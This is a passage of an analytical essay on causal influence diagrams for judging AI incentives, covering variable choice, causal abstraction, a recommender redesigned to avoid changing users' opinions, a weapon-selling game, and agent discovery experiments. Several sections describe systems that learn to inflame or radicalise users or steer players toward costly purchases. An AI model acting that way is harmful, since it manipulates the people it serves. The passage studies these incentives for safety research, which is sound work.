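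The same difficulty arises when lawyers argue about what caused an injury. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) uses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), the two throws play identical roles, and the standard definition counts both as causes. Once the modeller adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that anyone who wants to show that one thing rather than another was the cause needs a variable whose value would have been different if the other had been the cause. In court, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

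For the recommender, the two cases are a system that gets clicks by showing users content that suits them and one that gets clicks by changing their opinions. The variable "influenced user opinions" differs between them, but an analyst will look for it only if she already has both cases in mind.

### Whether philosophy narrows the choice

Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations between them correctly describe the effects of interventions. Halpern and Pearl take the same view in *Causes and Explanations*, and add that the choice of variables depends to some extent on what the model is for.

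The choice of variables is partly subjective, but Halpern and Hitchcock give several grounds for criticising it. Two variables should not be logically related. A model with one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says it loudly allows an intervention in which she says hello loudly without saying hello. A variable also needs enough values. If a hard push opens a door but any push sets off the alarm, a variable that records only whether someone pushed hard is enough to model the door but not the alarm.

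Their most useful example here is a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for whether there is a fire, the equations contradict each other, because he camps exactly when there is no fire and there is a fire exactly when he camps. With a single variable that has three values (no fire, fire in May, fire in June), the equations have a solution, but they imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Only separate variables for May and June give the right predictions. The recommender's two opinion nodes solve the same problem, so that choice was less free than it looked.

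Halpern and Hitchcock also propose a stability test, in which the modeller keeps adding variables and watches whether the verdict changes. She has grounds for accepting the model if the verdict settles, but an opposing lawyer has grounds for attacking it if the verdict keeps flipping. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that adding variables changes a verdict about causes only when it creates a new path, as happened with the rocks, but in 2011 they knew of no full mathematical account. The argument about dropping nodes supplies part of one for the instrumental control rule. In reverse, it shows that putting a variable in the middle of an existing path never changes the verdict on the nodes that were already there. So a diagram of posts and clicks passes the test however many times the analyst divides its one arrow, but this is evidence only about the variables she has included, not those she has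 left out.

Guidelines like these exclude bad models without singling out a good one. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) concludes that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and that the story being modelled doesn't settle which variables to use. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Jim Woodward's account, which explains causation in terms of interventions. Franklin-Hall argues that the account constrains the variables too little to show, as some people had hoped, why the fairly abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best available.

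Woodward thinks some choices of variables are better than others. In his view, the choice depends on the goal of the inquiry, but once the goal is precise enough, it is a matter of fact which variables serve it. I find this persuasive, but it is of limited help to defenders of causal influence diagrams. If the goal is to find out whether a recommender changes people's political opinions, the diagram almost certainly needs a node for political opinions. But people usually start by asking whether the recommender is safe, and that question leaves most of the choice of variables open.

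### When setting a variable is ambiguous

One constraint significantly restricts the choice of variables. It comes from a hypothetical study by Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, in which researchers want to know whether total cholesterol causes heart disease. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which tends to cause the disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. The population shares in the table follow from the probabilities in the paper.

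| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

About 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. But if a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the patient's risk becomes either 10% or 80%, depending on which component the treatment raised. So setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on risk. A randomised trial would still produce a single estimate, but it would not show that the estimate depended on which drug or diet was used.

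The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares the agent's utility with what it would have been if $X$ had taken a different value. An ambiguous $X$ makes this comparison unclear, and can also hide an effect from the analysis. Suppose a recommender's diagram has a node for "engagement", which an engineer measures by adding users' interest to their anger. Apolitical posts make users interested and political posts make them equally angry, so both kinds of post produce the same engagement, but angry users click more. The engineer tests whether the choice of post affects engagement, finds that it doesn't, and leaves out the arrow. The rule then excludes an instrumental control incentive on engagement, and the effect of anger becomes part of the direct arrow from posts to clicks, where readers of the diagram won't see it. If the node had kept interest and anger as separate values,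 the engineer would have found that posts affect it, and the rule would at least not have excluded the incentive.

*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* reports that practitioners and philosophers, including Woodward, have concluded from such cases that an analyst should use a variable as a cause only if it is clear enough what intervening on it amounts to. Total cholesterol fails this requirement in the example but meets it in a second version, where Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on the total. Raising the total to medium then gives a risk of 30% by either route. Total cholesterol is still a bad variable for predicting another disease that depends on HDL alone, so a node can be a suitable cause for one variable in a diagram but not for another.

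Redefining variables can cause problems even when no information is lost. For example, a person's height and weight can be replaced with their sum and difference, from which the originals can be calculated. Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that this kind of change can make a simple causal system look much more complicated. Independent variables can be replaced by correlated ones, although neither new variable causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. A graph without loops can turn into one with loops, which a causal influence diagram cannot represent.

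Choosing different variables can also create an incentive. Suppose the posts determine a user's interest in politics, $p$, but the clicks depend only on the user's interest in sport, $s$, which the posts do not affect. The choice of post then makes no difference to the clicks. If we instead describe the user by total interest, $x = p + s$, and leaning towards politics, $y = p - s$, the clicks depend on $s = (x - y)/2$. Arrows now run from the posts to both $x$ and $y$, and from both to the clicks. A post that raises $p$ by 1 raises $x$ and $y$ by 1 each, and the two effects on $s$ cancel. But if we change $x$ alone to the value it would have had under the other post, $s$ changes by a half, which changes the clicks. This satisfies the definition of an instrumental control incentive as well as the graphical rule. The recommender therefore has this incentive on both $x$ and $y$, even though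 it can't affect its own utility.

Spirtes thinks that intuitions about which variables are real (here $p$ and $s$) and which are artificial ($x$ and $y$) work well for particles, where each variable belongs to a different region of space. They work badly for psychology and social science, where the variables have no separate locations and researchers can't always tell whether a trait such as extraversion is one property or a mixture of several. The opinions of a recommender's users are like the variables in psychology and social science.

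### When a coarse model is faithful to a fine one

Theories of causal abstraction try to state exactly when a coarse model agrees with a finer one. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* explains a definition by Rubenstein and colleagues from 2017. It requires two translations. One, $\tau$, turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model. The other, $\omega$, turns each intervention on the fine model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model $Y$ is an exact transformation of the fine model $X$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the analyst allows,

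$$\tau\big(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

Intervening in the fine model and then translating the resulting probabilities (the left side) must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model (the right side). Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one fine one, and extending a fine intervention to further variables must never undo part of its coarse translation.

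Total cholesterol fails as a coarse variable because raising HDL and raising LDL both translate to "set the total to medium". The coarse model can give only one risk of heart disease for that setting, while the fine model gives 0.1 for raising HDL and 0.8 for raising LDL. In the second version of the example, the two routes give the same result for heart disease.

An analyst who has a fine model can use this constraint to show that a colleague's coarse node is inadequate. But the two-node model of the recommender satisfies the constraint if the only interventions on the list are choices of post and $\tau$ drops the user's opinion. The two-node and three-node models then agree about the clicks from either post, so the coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one, even though it contains no warning about opinions.

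The two-node model fails to match the three-node model only if the analyst adds "hold the user's opinion at calm" to the list of interventions. Political posts then get 0.2 clicks in the three-node model, and no choice of post in the two-node model produces that result. But she can add that intervention only if she has already thought of the user's opinion. Causal abstraction limits what she can truthfully claim with the variables she has named, but it doesn't require her to name others.

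Beckers and Halpern later tightened the definition for a different reason. According to the post, they found exact transformations that were no simpler than the original in any intuitive sense, so they added three progressively stricter definitions to capture what people mean by abstraction. Someone still has to decide which interventions matter before applying these definitions.

The fine model also needs a source. According to the post, each model rests on a finer one that people already trust, until they reach something like physics or computation. This is possible in principle for the parts of a system that run on a computer, because the complete computation exists and engineers can intervene on it, although finding useful variables in it would be an enormous job. The post makes this point about Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents, which starts from variables that someone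 has already picked out. Nobody has a trusted finer model of the people who use the system, and the recommender's most worrying node, influenced user opinions, is on the human side.

Testing such choices by experiment needs some care, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* In an invented dialogue, Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$ and asks Omar to test it by setting $B$ to 5, which she predicts will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that sets $B$ to 5, but $A$ changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ too, and has him try again until the result matches her prediction. If she counts an action as an intervention on $B$ only when it has the effects her model predicts, no result can contradict her model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading every causal model that fits the passive observations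 passes every test, and that several attractive requirements for linking actions to interventions produce the same circularity when combined.

One of the paper's authors, commenting under the forum post, called this problem one of the main reasons to doubt that Pearl's framework will provide a good mathematical theory of agency. Another commenter replied that any theory that uses statements of the form "if this were so, that would be so" has the same difficulty. The paper, however, describes five ways of linking actions to interventions that avoid the circularity. In all five, someone must decide which real actions count as setting a variable, without relying on whether the model's predictions come true. For the recommender, that would mean specifying, before any data come in, what an experimenter must do to a user to count as holding the user's opinions at calm.

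## What the arrows and the missing arrows assume

An analyst assumes more by leaving an arrow out than by drawing one. An arrow from the posts to the user's opinions means only that the posts may affect those opinions directly, and the effect could be large, tiny or zero. If she leaves the arrow out, she is claiming that the posts can change the user's opinions only through other variables in the diagram, whatever numbers anyone later adds.

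The graphical rules can exclude an incentive only because some arrows are missing. Suppose the analyst drew an arrow from each variable in the recommender diagram to every later one. Every variable after the decision would then be on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the diagram would admit an instrumental control incentive on all of them.

An unnecessary arrow into a chance or utility node can therefore cause a false alarm, while a wrongly omitted one can cause false reassurance. With information links, however, drawing one that doesn't exist can also cause false reassurance. If the grade-prediction diagram has a link from high school to the predicted grade, but the system never sees the high school, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the system would gain nothing from knowing race.

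Leaving out a variable can also be a causal claim. In a structural causal influence model, the outside factors that supply each variable's randomness must be independent of one another. If users' temperament affects both how heated their opinions get and how often they click, the analyst must give temperament its own node. Otherwise, she is claiming that opinions and clicks have no hidden common cause.

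### Identical data, different incentives

Data cannot always show whether an analyst has drawn the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues give examples in an appendix to their 2021 paper. In one, a decision affects a variable $X$ in each of two diagrams. The first diagram has an arrow from $X$ to the utility, while in the second the decision affects the utility directly and $X$ does not affect it. The two diagrams can give identical probabilities under every policy, yet only the first admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

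This could happen with the recommender if all users became heated after seeing political posts and none did after seeing apolitical posts. Political posts might then get more clicks because the users are heated or because the posts are political, and we couldn't tell which from any record of posts, opinions and clicks.

Randomness doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier three-node example, a political post heated the opinions of half the users who saw it, and users with heated opinions clicked more. In a rival model, half of all users are excitable. Political posts heat only the excitable users' opinions, and clicks depend on temperament, not opinion. If each user sees one post, the two models produce the same records.

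| | Opinion affects clicks | Temperament affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users whom a political post heats | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Click rate on political posts, heated users | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Click rate on political posts, calm users | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Click rate on apolitical posts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Click rate on political posts if someone keeps every user calm | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | yes | no |

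Assigning posts to users at random would not distinguish the models, because they predict the same results for every policy, including a random one. To distinguish them, someone would have to intervene on the opinions themselves.

The recommender also shows political posts in both models, and its behaviour differs between them only when something changes. If the platform found a way to keep its users calm, the recommender would switch to apolitical posts in the first model and keep showing political posts in the second. A company therefore needs to consider the incentive if it wants to redesign the system, but not if it only wants to forecast next week's posts.

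Everitt and colleagues also compare two diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow. Suppose a grade predictor is given applicants' test scores, which correlate with their confidence. If confidence raises scores, making an applicant more confident could change her predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on confidence. The diagram admits no such incentive if good scores raise confidence, even though the same statistics can fit both directions.

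So the analyst needs another source of causal knowledge, such as the system's design. The arrows into the utility node seem the safest to assume, since the designers decide what the objective depends on.

### The redesigned recommender

In 2020, Carey and colleagues proposed a way to remove the recommender's instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. They thought designers could do little about the effect of posts on opinions, so they changed the objective. The redesigned system maximises predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using predictions based on the posts and a model of the user's original opinions. In the diagram, the new utility node, "predicted clicks", has arrows from the posts and the model but none from influenced opinions.

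Everitt and colleagues reused this example in 2021 and concluded that the new diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. It still admits one on predicted clicks, so the system has reason to choose posts that suit the user.

In 2022, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that the same diagram fits two very different systems, depending on how the click predictor is made. Engineers could build it to estimate whether a user who still held her original opinions would click. They could also train it on past users' clicks, as is common in practice. Those users clicked after the posts had affected them, so the predictions include the effect of changing people's opinions.

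The probabilities from the three-node example show how much this matters. All users start out calm, and an apolitical post gets 0.3 clicks.

| Share of users whom political posts heat | What the predictor estimates | Predicted clicks for a political post | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | clicks of past users | 0.4 | political |
| Half | clicks of a user who stays calm | 0.2 | apolitical |
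| One in ten | clicks of past users | 0.24 | apolitical |
| One in ten | clicks of a user who stays calm | 0.2 | apolitical |

With the predictor trained on past users, the redesigned recommender makes exactly the same choices as the original. Both heat users only when that gets more clicks.

The arrows in the diagram are nonetheless correct for both systems. If someone changed a user's opinion after training, the prediction for that user would stay the same, because it depends only on the post and the model of her original opinions. But the diagram doesn't show that one rule depends on another. Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each ordinary variable a mechanism node, which stands for the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism node for a decision stands for the agent's policy. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first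 rule would change the second, once any learning is complete.

When the predictor learns from past users, an arrow runs from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the policy. If political posts began to inflame fewer people, a retrained predictor would give those posts lower scores, and the recommender would show something else. Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence, because the system adapts to how its posts change people. That seems right in this example. If the predictor estimates only what the original user would click on, there is no arrow from the mechanism for influenced opinions.

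Kenton and colleagues conclude from this case that, in general, an analyst can trust the graphical rules only if no mechanism nodes except those for decisions have incoming arrows. They think this assumption is often reasonable because causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, the law relating altitude to temperature is the same in every country, even though the altitudes differ.

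The independence assumption is harder to satisfy in machine-learning systems than in the atmosphere. If engineers train a component on data, its rule depends on whatever produced the data. Besides the policy, a system may contain a trained click predictor, user model or reward model. Kenton and colleagues themselves expect data that reinforcement-learning agents generate during training to violate the assumption. It therefore probably fails for many of the systems that safety researchers most want to analyse.

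The condition is still useful because the analyst can check it one node at a time by asking whether anyone trained the rule, and on what. The engineers usually know the answer, and this is much easier to check than whether she has left out an important variable.

Adding ordinary nodes is only sometimes a substitute. Suppose the recommender's own posts supply the data for its next predictor, and its objective includes later predicted clicks. The analyst can then draw a path from posts through influenced opinions, actual clicks and the next predictor to later predicted clicks, and the rule will allow an incentive on opinions. But if the engineers trained the predictor once, on other people's data, the recommender's decision comes too late to affect the training data, so adding nodes cannot create such a path.

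This case counts against the claim that diagrams expose assumptions that prose hides. Carey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the click prediction must not include the effect of changing the user's opinions, and Everitt and colleagues repeated the warning. Readers could tell from the text, but not from the diagram alone, which kind of predictor they meant. The mechanised diagram does show the difference, but it came two years after the 2020 warning.

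### Item rankings and gameplay knowledge

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argued in a forum post, *Counterfactual control incentives*, that a predictor designed to estimate the right quantity can still learn the wrong one. Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons to its players and uses an algorithm to choose each new player's opponent. If a skilled opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may credit the weapon and buy one. To discourage the algorithm from exploiting this, the designers could have it maximise the purchases that players would make if their rankings of the weapons had not changed, everything else being equal.

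This works if the match changes nothing relevant except the rankings. Suppose a cheap longsword and a flashy, expensive sword are equally good, and a player learns the same thing about using swords whether her opponent uses one or the other. With her original ranking restored, the algorithm predicts that she will buy the cheap sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

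Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace ranks maces more highly and begins to learn to use one. The table below adds invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

| Opponent's weapon | Actual purchase | Prediction with original ranking, if ranking drives purchases | Prediction with original ranking, if gameplay knowledge drives purchases |
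|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | 20 | 5 | 20 |

In the algorithm's data, a higher ranking for maces always comes with new knowledge of maces. The data include no player who has the knowledge but keeps her original ranking, so ranking and knowledge each explain the purchases perfectly. If the algorithm learns the explanation based on knowledge, it continues to promote maces even when the original ranking is restored. The algorithm has the same problem as the analyst with two statistically equivalent diagrams.

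With enough players, the missing combination will eventually turn up, but perhaps only in odd cases. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is more powerful and buys the mace because it looks good. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponent based on the artist's taste.

Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. Armstrong and Gorman showed how easily this happens, and that designers still have to work out what "everything else" covers in the phrase "everything else being equal".

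In comments under the post, Koen Holtman, who had developed similar agent designs, objected to Armstrong and Gorman's diagram of the game. When they added a node for gameplay knowledge, they removed the direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases. Removing it implies that an opponent can affect purchases only through rankings and knowledge. Holtman pointed out that an opponent who was sure to win and then steal the player's possessions would also increase sales, because the player would need replacements. He also drew an arrow between knowledge and rankings, a connection their diagram left implicit.

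Holtman is right about the missing arrow, and the diagram let him point to the exact place where he disagreed, as defenders of such diagrams promise. But adding the arrow doesn't fix the redesign, because it gives the algorithm a third explanation that fits the same data. In this explanation, purchases depend directly on the opponent, which would also lead the algorithm to promote maces. Holtman suggests also restoring gameplay knowledge, and any other variables that designers can separate out of the direct arrow, to their original values. As he notes, this would make the algorithm steadily worse at increasing sales, and choosing opponents at random would be easier.

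Holtman also describes a case in which the redesigned recommender does what its designers want. It offers a user five posts in turn, and she leaves as soon as she declines to click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she clicks on it, she becomes so interested in pandas that she clicks on all the others. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. The redesigned recommender plans with her original opinions, so it gives every panda post a probability of 0.4. It calculates an average of only about 0.66 clicks for five panda posts and shows her cat posts instead.

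For this to work, the predictor must give the fifth panda post the same low probability as the first. A predictor trained on records of ordinary browsing would not do this. Carey and colleagues had suggested training on users who each saw only one post. Holtman agreed that this could work, but he thought it would severely limit the useful training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

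### When a side effect looks like a goal

The diagrams' developers replied in the same discussion that an agent may well influence a variable on which it has no control incentive, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They said the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals and excludes side effects. They had recently renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer.

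Given what the reply says the concept means, a harmful side effect is no counterexample to the graphical rule, but the redesign may still fail to protect anyone. Armstrong and Gorman's side responded that the situation is more dangerous than the reply suggests, because an algorithm can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The developers accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties". The game's algorithm could choose the manipulative opponent every time, though people tend to think of side effects as haphazard. It makes little difference to a player who has just bought a mace whether her ranking was the means or a by-product.

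In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) address the problem by proposing to train agents to disregard any gain from influencing certain sensitive variables. They treat the redesigned recommender, whose designers freeze a model of the user's preferences, as an example of this approach. But they acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. A puzzle box is stable in this sense because it survives fumbling and even use as a mallet, although it comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots.

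Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. They also give a case in which beliefs would be unstable. If the content that most interests a user, given her current views, is also the content that would radicalise her, then a recommender designed only to interest her would radicalise her too. One example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open challenge.

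An arrow can't show how stable users' opinions are. The redesigned recommender's diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, which Holtman describes as a clear warning that the system may change those opinions. But the arrow is the same whether the posts make users slightly fonder of pandas or turn them into extremists. Finding out how large and harmful the side effects are requires studying the users.

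### Whether anyone can avoid causal assumptions

A defender can reply that every method of predicting incentives relies on uncertain causal assumptions. Carey and colleagues say that it is impossible to infer incentives without such assumptions, and cite *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019). Strategic classification is the study of how people change their behaviour in response to an algorithm that judges them.

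Suppose a software company's algorithm favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants start contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the algorithm has encouraged them to improve. If being a good engineer merely makes people more likely to contribute, they are gaming the algorithm. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier $f$ produces as

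$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_f] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is an applicant's skill before she adapts to the classifier and $Y_f$ is her skill afterwards.

They prove that designing classifiers that produce improvement is at least as hard as finding the directions of the arrows in a causal graph. A procedure for designing such classifiers would take data and the costs of changing each feature, and return either a classifier that produces improvement or "none exists". To find the direction of the arrow between contributions and skill, a researcher sets skill as the quality to improve and sets the costs so high that people can't practically change anything except contributions. The arrow runs from contributions to skill if the procedure returns a classifier, and the other way if it returns "none exists". By repeating this for every connected pair of variables, she can find the direction of every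 arrow, which passive data can't generally reveal. The proof assumes that people can always raise the average value of an effect by changing one of its causes, which holds in many causal models but not all.

The theorem is a weaker precedent than Carey and colleagues imply. It concerns the incentives that a classifier creates for people, whereas causal influence diagrams mainly concern the system's own incentives. Miller and colleagues point out this difference themselves. The statistically equivalent diagrams in Everitt and colleagues' appendix are better evidence. If two models make the same predictions under every policy but imply different incentives, data from running those policies cannot show which model is right.

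Some researchers resist describing strategic classification in causal terms. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it is sometimes meaningless to classify an observed feature as causal or non-causal, because people change it by changing other, unobserved factors. An exam score may rise because a student studied or because she cheated. The paper instead uses a probabilistic model that doesn't require this classification. But the objection applies to features that combine different causes, such as total cholesterol, and the paper illustrates it with a causal graph. The objection is a reason to be careful about causal labels, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the effects of a new rule without causal assumptions.

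The need for such assumptions is a good reason not to rely on data alone, but a weaker reason to use causal influence diagrams in particular, because people can also state causal assumptions in equations, simulations or ordinary sentences. The arrows also don't always show whether a reward will lead to improvement. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a classifier rewards only an effect of the desired quality, yet the quality itself still improves. In hiring, this could happen if a company rewarded high test scores and the easiest way to raise a score was to become more skilled. Whether it happens depends on how hard each feature is to change, which the graph doesn't contain.

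The sceptic objects that the hard part is knowing what to draw, not that the diagrams make causal assumptions. The theorem supports her objection. Miller and colleagues identify finding the directions of the arrows as the difficulty, and the graphical rules can't be applied until someone has drawn those arrows.

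## Deciding which parts of a system count as agents and goals

Even with good variables and correct arrows, an analyst still has to decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. This is easy for the recommender, because its designers built one component to choose posts and gave it one objective. Other systems have several components that learn from different objectives, and mislabelling them can reverse the conclusion. That was the problem with the training design Christiano raised in 2019.

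### An actor, a critic and four diagrams

The design is an actor-critic learner, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a version that acts once. The critic outputs $Q$, a list of estimates, one for each action. The actor's action $A$ affects the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

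The arrows therefore run from $Q$ and $A$ to $Y$, from $A$ through $S$ to $R$, and from $R$ and $Y$ to $W$. There is no arrow from $Q$ to $A$, because in this model the actor adapts to the critic's estimates through training.

A modeller could reasonably treat the actor as a mechanism that carries out the critic's advice, and label only $Q$ as a decision and only $W$ as a utility. The only directed path from $Q$ to $W$ then runs through $Y$. Neither the state nor the reward is on that path, so the rule excludes an instrumental control incentive for either.

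That conclusion is wrong in any practical sense, because the system steers the state towards whatever earns more reward. Suppose one action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 5. The critic learns these figures, and the actor takes the second action. If engineers swap the rewards and retrain the system, the critic's estimates swap too, and the actor takes the first action.

Kenton and colleagues draw the system in four ways.

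| Diagram | Decisions and their utilities | Incentive on state and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | $A$ with $Y$; $Q$ with $W$ | single-agent rule does not apply |
| Two agents, mechanised | worked out from links between mechanism nodes | not assessed directly |
| Critic as the only agent | $Q$ with $W$ | excluded, wrongly |
| Coarse version with one agent | $A$ with $R$ | admitted, as expected |

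They consider the two-agent diagram correct because, in the mechanised version, the critic's rule responds directly to how actions affect the state, while the actor's rule responds only because the critic's has changed. An analyst who labels the actor as machinery leaves out the actor's adaptation.

But the correct diagram doesn't produce the expected answer either. Applying the rule to each agent separately fails because the critic's output cannot affect the state, and the actor's utility is not downstream of the state. Kenton and colleagues conclude that someone would have to develop a multi-agent incentive concept that captures what the actor and critic do jointly.

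The expected answer comes from the coarse diagram, which leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent that chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this diagram accurate too, but less detailed. Removing detail from the recommender's diagram hid the warning about users' opinions, but here it produces the right warning. An analyst can't predict from the rules which effect removing detail will have.

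### Finding the mouse's goal by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose replacing the analyst's guess with an experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

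In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility ($U$) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

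The experimenter changes the mechanisms, which here are the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for placing the cheese. Each change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, and she records the mouse's behaviour once it has finished learning. She would learn nothing about the mouse's goals from a change made in a single trial after that, because the mouse could not adapt to it.

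| What the experimenter sets up | Chance of cheese if mouse chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it is, with either kind of ice | 0.5 | 0.5 | no difference |
| Mouse lands on a random side, with either placement of the cheese | 0.5 | 0.5 | no difference |

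Moving the cheese or altering the ice changes the mouse's rule. The experimenter therefore draws links from the mechanisms for $U$ and $X$ to the mechanism for $D$.

Next, she tests which variable the mouse values for its own sake. If she makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. $U$ has nothing downstream to cut off, so she can't run the same test on it, and that link survives. She also checks that the mouse adapts because of what its choice leads to. When it lands on a random side whatever it chooses, it stops responding to where the cheese is.

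A link that passes both tests is a terminal link. The link from the mechanism for $U$ to the mechanism for $D$ passes both, which makes $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility. $X$ remains a chance node. In a larger system, decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. For the actor-critic learner, the procedure finds two separate groups of decisions and utilities, one for the actor and one for the critic.

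The experimenter has to try changes that are large enough. If the mouse's position matched its choice with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, going right would still be better, by 0.58 to 0.42, and she would see no adaptation. The number of experiments also grows quickly, because the procedure as written tests each pair of variables under every combination of settings for the remaining variables, and each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations. In a comment under the forum post that presented the paper, Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which accounts only for the growth in the number of pairs.

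### What the experiment takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. The decisions and utilities fall into separate groups, one for each agent, and within each group the decisions can affect the utilities.
2. Every agent makes its best choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed.
3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
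4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

The assumption about ties is harmless, but the one about separate groups requires the analyst to know roughly how many agents there are and how their goals relate, which is much of what she wanted to find out. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the AI system share a utility, and the procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues also describe a game in which one agent's choice directly affects only the other agent's utility. The procedure misses the agent making that choice and labels its decision and utility as chance nodes. Kenton and colleagues could recognise both errors because they had drawn the true diagrams first.

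The assumption of best choices excludes a system that has a goal but doesn't notice a change, or is too limited to respond well to it. An experimenter studying such a system would see no adaptation and could conclude that there was no agent. The assumption that only decisions adapt for the sake of consequences is almost a definition of a decision, so the procedure can't test it. The last assumption is realistic for a simulated mouse, because its programmer can change the ice, but nobody can make users' opinions depend on posts in any way she likes.

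Even when all five hold, the labels depend on which variables the analyst included. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an example whose variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables included | Labelled as decision | Labelled as utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
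| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

They find all three reasonable, and all three are reasonable descriptions of what a designer does. But a safety analyst who used the third set of variables would wrongly conclude that the designer's goal was a certain kind of thermometer rather than accurate readings. Kenton accepted that the number of agents could change with the coarseness of the variables. He expected that whether a system contains any agent would not, though he had no proof. The actor-critic learner fits this, with two agents in the detailed diagram and one in the coarse diagram.

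The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces, because that policy stays fixed after training. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. But this means the definition may not apply to the part of the system that a company deploys.

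### What counts as a policy

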